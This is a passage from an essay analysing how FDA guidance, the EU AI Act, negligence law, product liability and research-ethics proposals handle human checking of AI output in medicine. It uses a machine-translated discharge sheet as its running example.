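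Urgent decisions fail the fourth criterion because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the program's output. The FDA cites automation bias as a reason, since people rely more on a machine's suggestion when they are under time pressure. So a program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble can escape regulation, while one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours cannot. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has not defined the boundary between urgent and non-urgent decisions.

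The guidance also treats software that gives a single answer more leniently. The FDA reads the third criterion as excluding such software, but it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. GPT-4's lists of five diagnoses misled US radiologists more often than its single diagnoses did, so requiring a list might not be safer, even though a list reminds the doctor of alternatives.

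### Can a doctor review the basis of a language model's advice?

Whether a doctor can review the basis for a model's answer depends on what counts as the basis. If it means the process that produced the answer, a doctor cannot review it, because nobody can read through a model's weights or all of its training text. In *FDA loosens the reins*, the law firm McDermott advises makers of language-model products to consider whether doctors can complete an independent review without access to the training data. The reasons a model writes out may not describe how it reached the answer.

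If the basis means the evidence for the recommendation, a doctor often can review it. A system that quotes a treatment guideline gives the doctor a passage to read and compare with the patient's record. This is closer to the FDA's recommendation to identify sources that the intended user can find and understand. The agency's guidance describes a program that drafts a summary and suggests a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings. The FDA would not enforce the device rules against that program unless the program used information that nobody could trace to accepted sources. Carey reported in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that the January changes could lead to wider use of language models in radiology.

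CORA's misleading citations in the dermatology study showed that people can read the evidence and still misjudge it. Those citations might still count in CORA's favour under the fourth criterion, which concerns what the maker intends the software to make possible. The FDA mentions that some developers may need to test how people use their software. A stricter version of the criterion would require developers to plant wrong recommendations and measure how many of them doctors reject.

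The legal distinction makes sense in principle. If doctors can check each recommendation, the FDA can leave the checking to them. Otherwise, it can examine evidence of how the software performs over many patients, which is what a reliabilist would want. The risk is software that appears to allow review but in practice doesn't, because then neither the doctor nor the FDA is checking it.

The criterion is little help to the doctor with the Chinese sheet. The FDA's examples of potentially exempt software include a program that helps a professional prepare discharge papers by gathering possible aftercare instructions, which the doctor can read in English. A general translation program makes no recommendation about treatment, so the safety of the Chinese version depends mainly on the translator rule.

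### Competent overseers under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

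Not all of these duties apply yet. Under the Act as passed, they start on August 2, 2026 for a list of high-risk uses, such as triage of emergency patients, and on August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. As of December 2026, the duties for AI in medical devices have not started under either timetable, and those for emergency triage have started only under the original one.

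Awareness of automation bias is not enough for someone who lacks the knowledge to judge the output. The doctors in Pakistan had been trained in the weaknesses of language models, but wrong suggestions still misled them. Such training also would not enable someone who cannot read Chinese to check Chinese text.

The two articles require more than awareness, but "necessary competence" could mean either competence in medicine and in operating the software, which the doctor has, or enough knowledge to interpret the particular output correctly, in which case the hospital would need someone who reads Chinese. The second reading fits the purpose of oversight better, because the power to override a system is of little use to someone who can't tell when to use it. However, Article 14 requires its safeguards only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate, which gives an organisation room to argue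 for less.

Lawmakers were more specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. A second check is useful there because people can compare two photographs, but two doctors who read no Chinese would add very little to each other's checks of a discharge sheet. A general translation program probably isn't on the high-risk list, so a European hospital may have none of these duties when it uses one to translate a sheet.

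### Paying for the harm afterwards

Courts decide who should pay for a mistake after it has happened. In a US malpractice case, the patient usually has to show that the doctor did less than a reasonably competent doctor would have done, and that this caused the harm. Showing that the doctor was wrong is usually not enough, because a doctor can meet that standard and still make a mistake.

The standard of care depends partly on what other doctors do, and many of them informally use Google Translate, so a risky practice could look reasonable because it is common. The patient's lawyer could cite the federal translator rule to argue that competent hospitals arrange a review, although courts differ on how much violating a regulation proves.

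For ordinary negligence, some US courts have used a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A person is careless if they skip a precaution whose burden B is smaller than the chance of harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L:

B < P × L

Suppose a translator's review costs $40 a sheet, 2% of unreviewed sheets contain a dangerous error, and each such error causes $10,000 of harm on average. The expected harm is $200 a sheet, so the hospital is careless to skip the review. Even if the translator catches only half the errors, a review prevents an expected $100 of harm. If no translator is available, the burden is the harm of making the patient wait or rely on the English version, which could exceed $200.

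Youdelman and de Kervor cite a review of 35 malpractice and negligence cases from 2005 to 2009 in which language barriers played a significant part. The cases cost over $5 million in damages, settlements and legal fees, an average of just over $140,000 each. In 32, the providers had not used competent interpreters, and in 12 they had relied on relatives or friends, including two children. The cases show that failing to arrange competent language help can be expensive, but they are too old to indicate how a jury would treat a doctor who used a modern translation program and checked the backtranslation.

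Mock juries provide some evidence about how jurors judge doctors who disagree with an AI. In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues published an experiment in the journal *NEJM AI* in which US adults read about a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed brain bleed or a missed lung cancer. The radiologist's mistake was the same whether or not the AI had caught the problem. About 50% sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the brain bleed, and about 73% did when the AI had found it. For the lung cancer, the figures were roughly 64% and 79%.

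Some of that difference is reasonable, because a warning gives a radiologist a reason to look again. But participants knew that the AI had been right, which the radiologist could not have known. If half of a program's warnings are false alarms, a careful radiologist will often dismiss one. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong tended to help the radiologist, so a court that hears about a warning should also hear how reliable such warnings are. If courts don't hear this, doctors may learn that agreeing with the AI is safest for them, even when they have good reason to doubt it.

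### Proving that the software was at fault

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim compensation from makers of software, including AI. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. A patient does not have to show that the maker was careless, but normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage.

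Technical complexity can make it excessively difficult for a patient to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. In that case, a patient who shows that either is likely can ask the court to presume it, and the maker then has to disprove it. A patient harmed by a diagnostic program would not need to explain which of its weights produced the wrong answer.

In the translation case, complexity is less of a problem than it seems, because a court has months to hire a bilingual expert, who can confirm in minutes that the drug's name is garbled. The patient's lawyer can therefore get the check that the doctor could not get that evening. Proving that the program was defective would be harder, because one wrong sentence isn't enough. The legal test is whether the product provides the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a maker who warned hospitals against unreviewed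 medical use could argue that its product did. The patient might then have a better claim against the hospital under national law.

Compensation also reaches only patients who find out what happened. A patient who skips a drug because its name makes no sense, and then has a seizure, may blame the seizure on epilepsy.

### Authors who answer for work an AI did

Researchers who publish AI-assisted work face a similar problem, but they can usually wait. According to Stoyanov and Ilieva's *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research* (2026), existing guidance makes human authors responsible for the content, requires them to disclose substantial AI use, and bars AI systems from authorship. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors also requires each author to agree to ensure that someone investigates and resolves any question about the work's accuracy. Like Hardwig's 99 physicists, an author can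 accept that duty without personally checking every part, as long as someone can answer the questions.

Stoyanov and Ilieva argue that accepting responsibility is not enough, and that neither is checking. For a claim g, they define V(g) as 1 if people have completed the verification that this kind of claim needs, and 0 if they haven't. R(g) is the set of identifiable people who accept responsibility for presenting the claim, and P(g) is 1 if they present it as justified. Their condition is

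P(g) = 1 ⟹ V(g) = 1 and R(g) ≠ ∅

Under the framework, nobody should present a claim as justified unless people have finished verifying it and at least one named person answers for it, however much of the work an AI did. The framework is a proposal that no journal has to follow. Under it, an author can't make up for unread citations by promising to take the blame, and a team can't publish a well-checked result that no member will defend. Authors also can't leave the verification to peer reviewers, because they must finish it before they submit.

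V(g) = 1 means only that the required checks took place. The claim may still be false, and the checks may even show that it is. Deciding which checks are enough is difficult because the framework has only "complete" and "incomplete". Under a badly designed procedure, a backtranslation that hides errors could count as completing verification. The condition is therefore only as protective as the standard for verification, which has to be based on evidence about which errors each check misses.

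Responsible authors must also understand the essential evidence and reasoning behind the claim, though they don't have to reproduce every technical step. Read strictly, this would prevent a mathematician from presenting a theorem with an AI-written proof that only Lean has checked until somebody understood the argument. That seems too strict, because Lean's check is excellent evidence for the theorem. A more sensible reading would let the author present the theorem as formally proved while admitting that nobody can yet explain why it holds.

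### When no qualified checker exists

Suppose a hospital cannot find a translator or interpreter for the language a patient reads, and the doctor has only a translation program. The next table applies each rule to this case, or to the nearest case the rule covers.

| Rule | What happens without a qualified checker |
|---|---|
| US translator review | The hospital keeps looking. In an emergency it may use the translation and have it checked later. |
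| FDA review criterion | Decision software that doctors cannot review becomes a regulated device, and the FDA can examine its overall performance. |
| EU oversight duties | For a high-risk system, the hospital has nobody suitable to appoint. It must train or hire someone, or stop using the system. |
| Negligence law | The doctor may go ahead if that is reasonable, and a court may examine the choice later. |
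| EU product liability | The maker may have to pay if the product was defective and caused harm. |
| Stoyanov and Ilieva's condition | Researchers may not present the claim as justified, though they can publish it as an open question. |

Refusing to go ahead works well for a research paper, because a reader loses little by waiting a month for a result, but not for the patient, who needs to know tonight which drugs to take. A rule for patients therefore has to cover what to do in the meantime. Among these rules, only the HHS letter comes close, because it permits translating first and checking later, on the assumption that a translator will eventually be available.

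The FDA's approach can work even when nobody can check an individual output, but regulators still need reference answers or patients' later outcomes to test the software. For a rare language, even a few bilingual reviewers could meet this need by grading a sample of translations in advance, although they could never be on call every night. Hospitals whose patients speak the same rare language could pool their samples and publish the error rates. No rule in the table requires this, and without those figures the doctor at midnight has to guess how risky the translation is.
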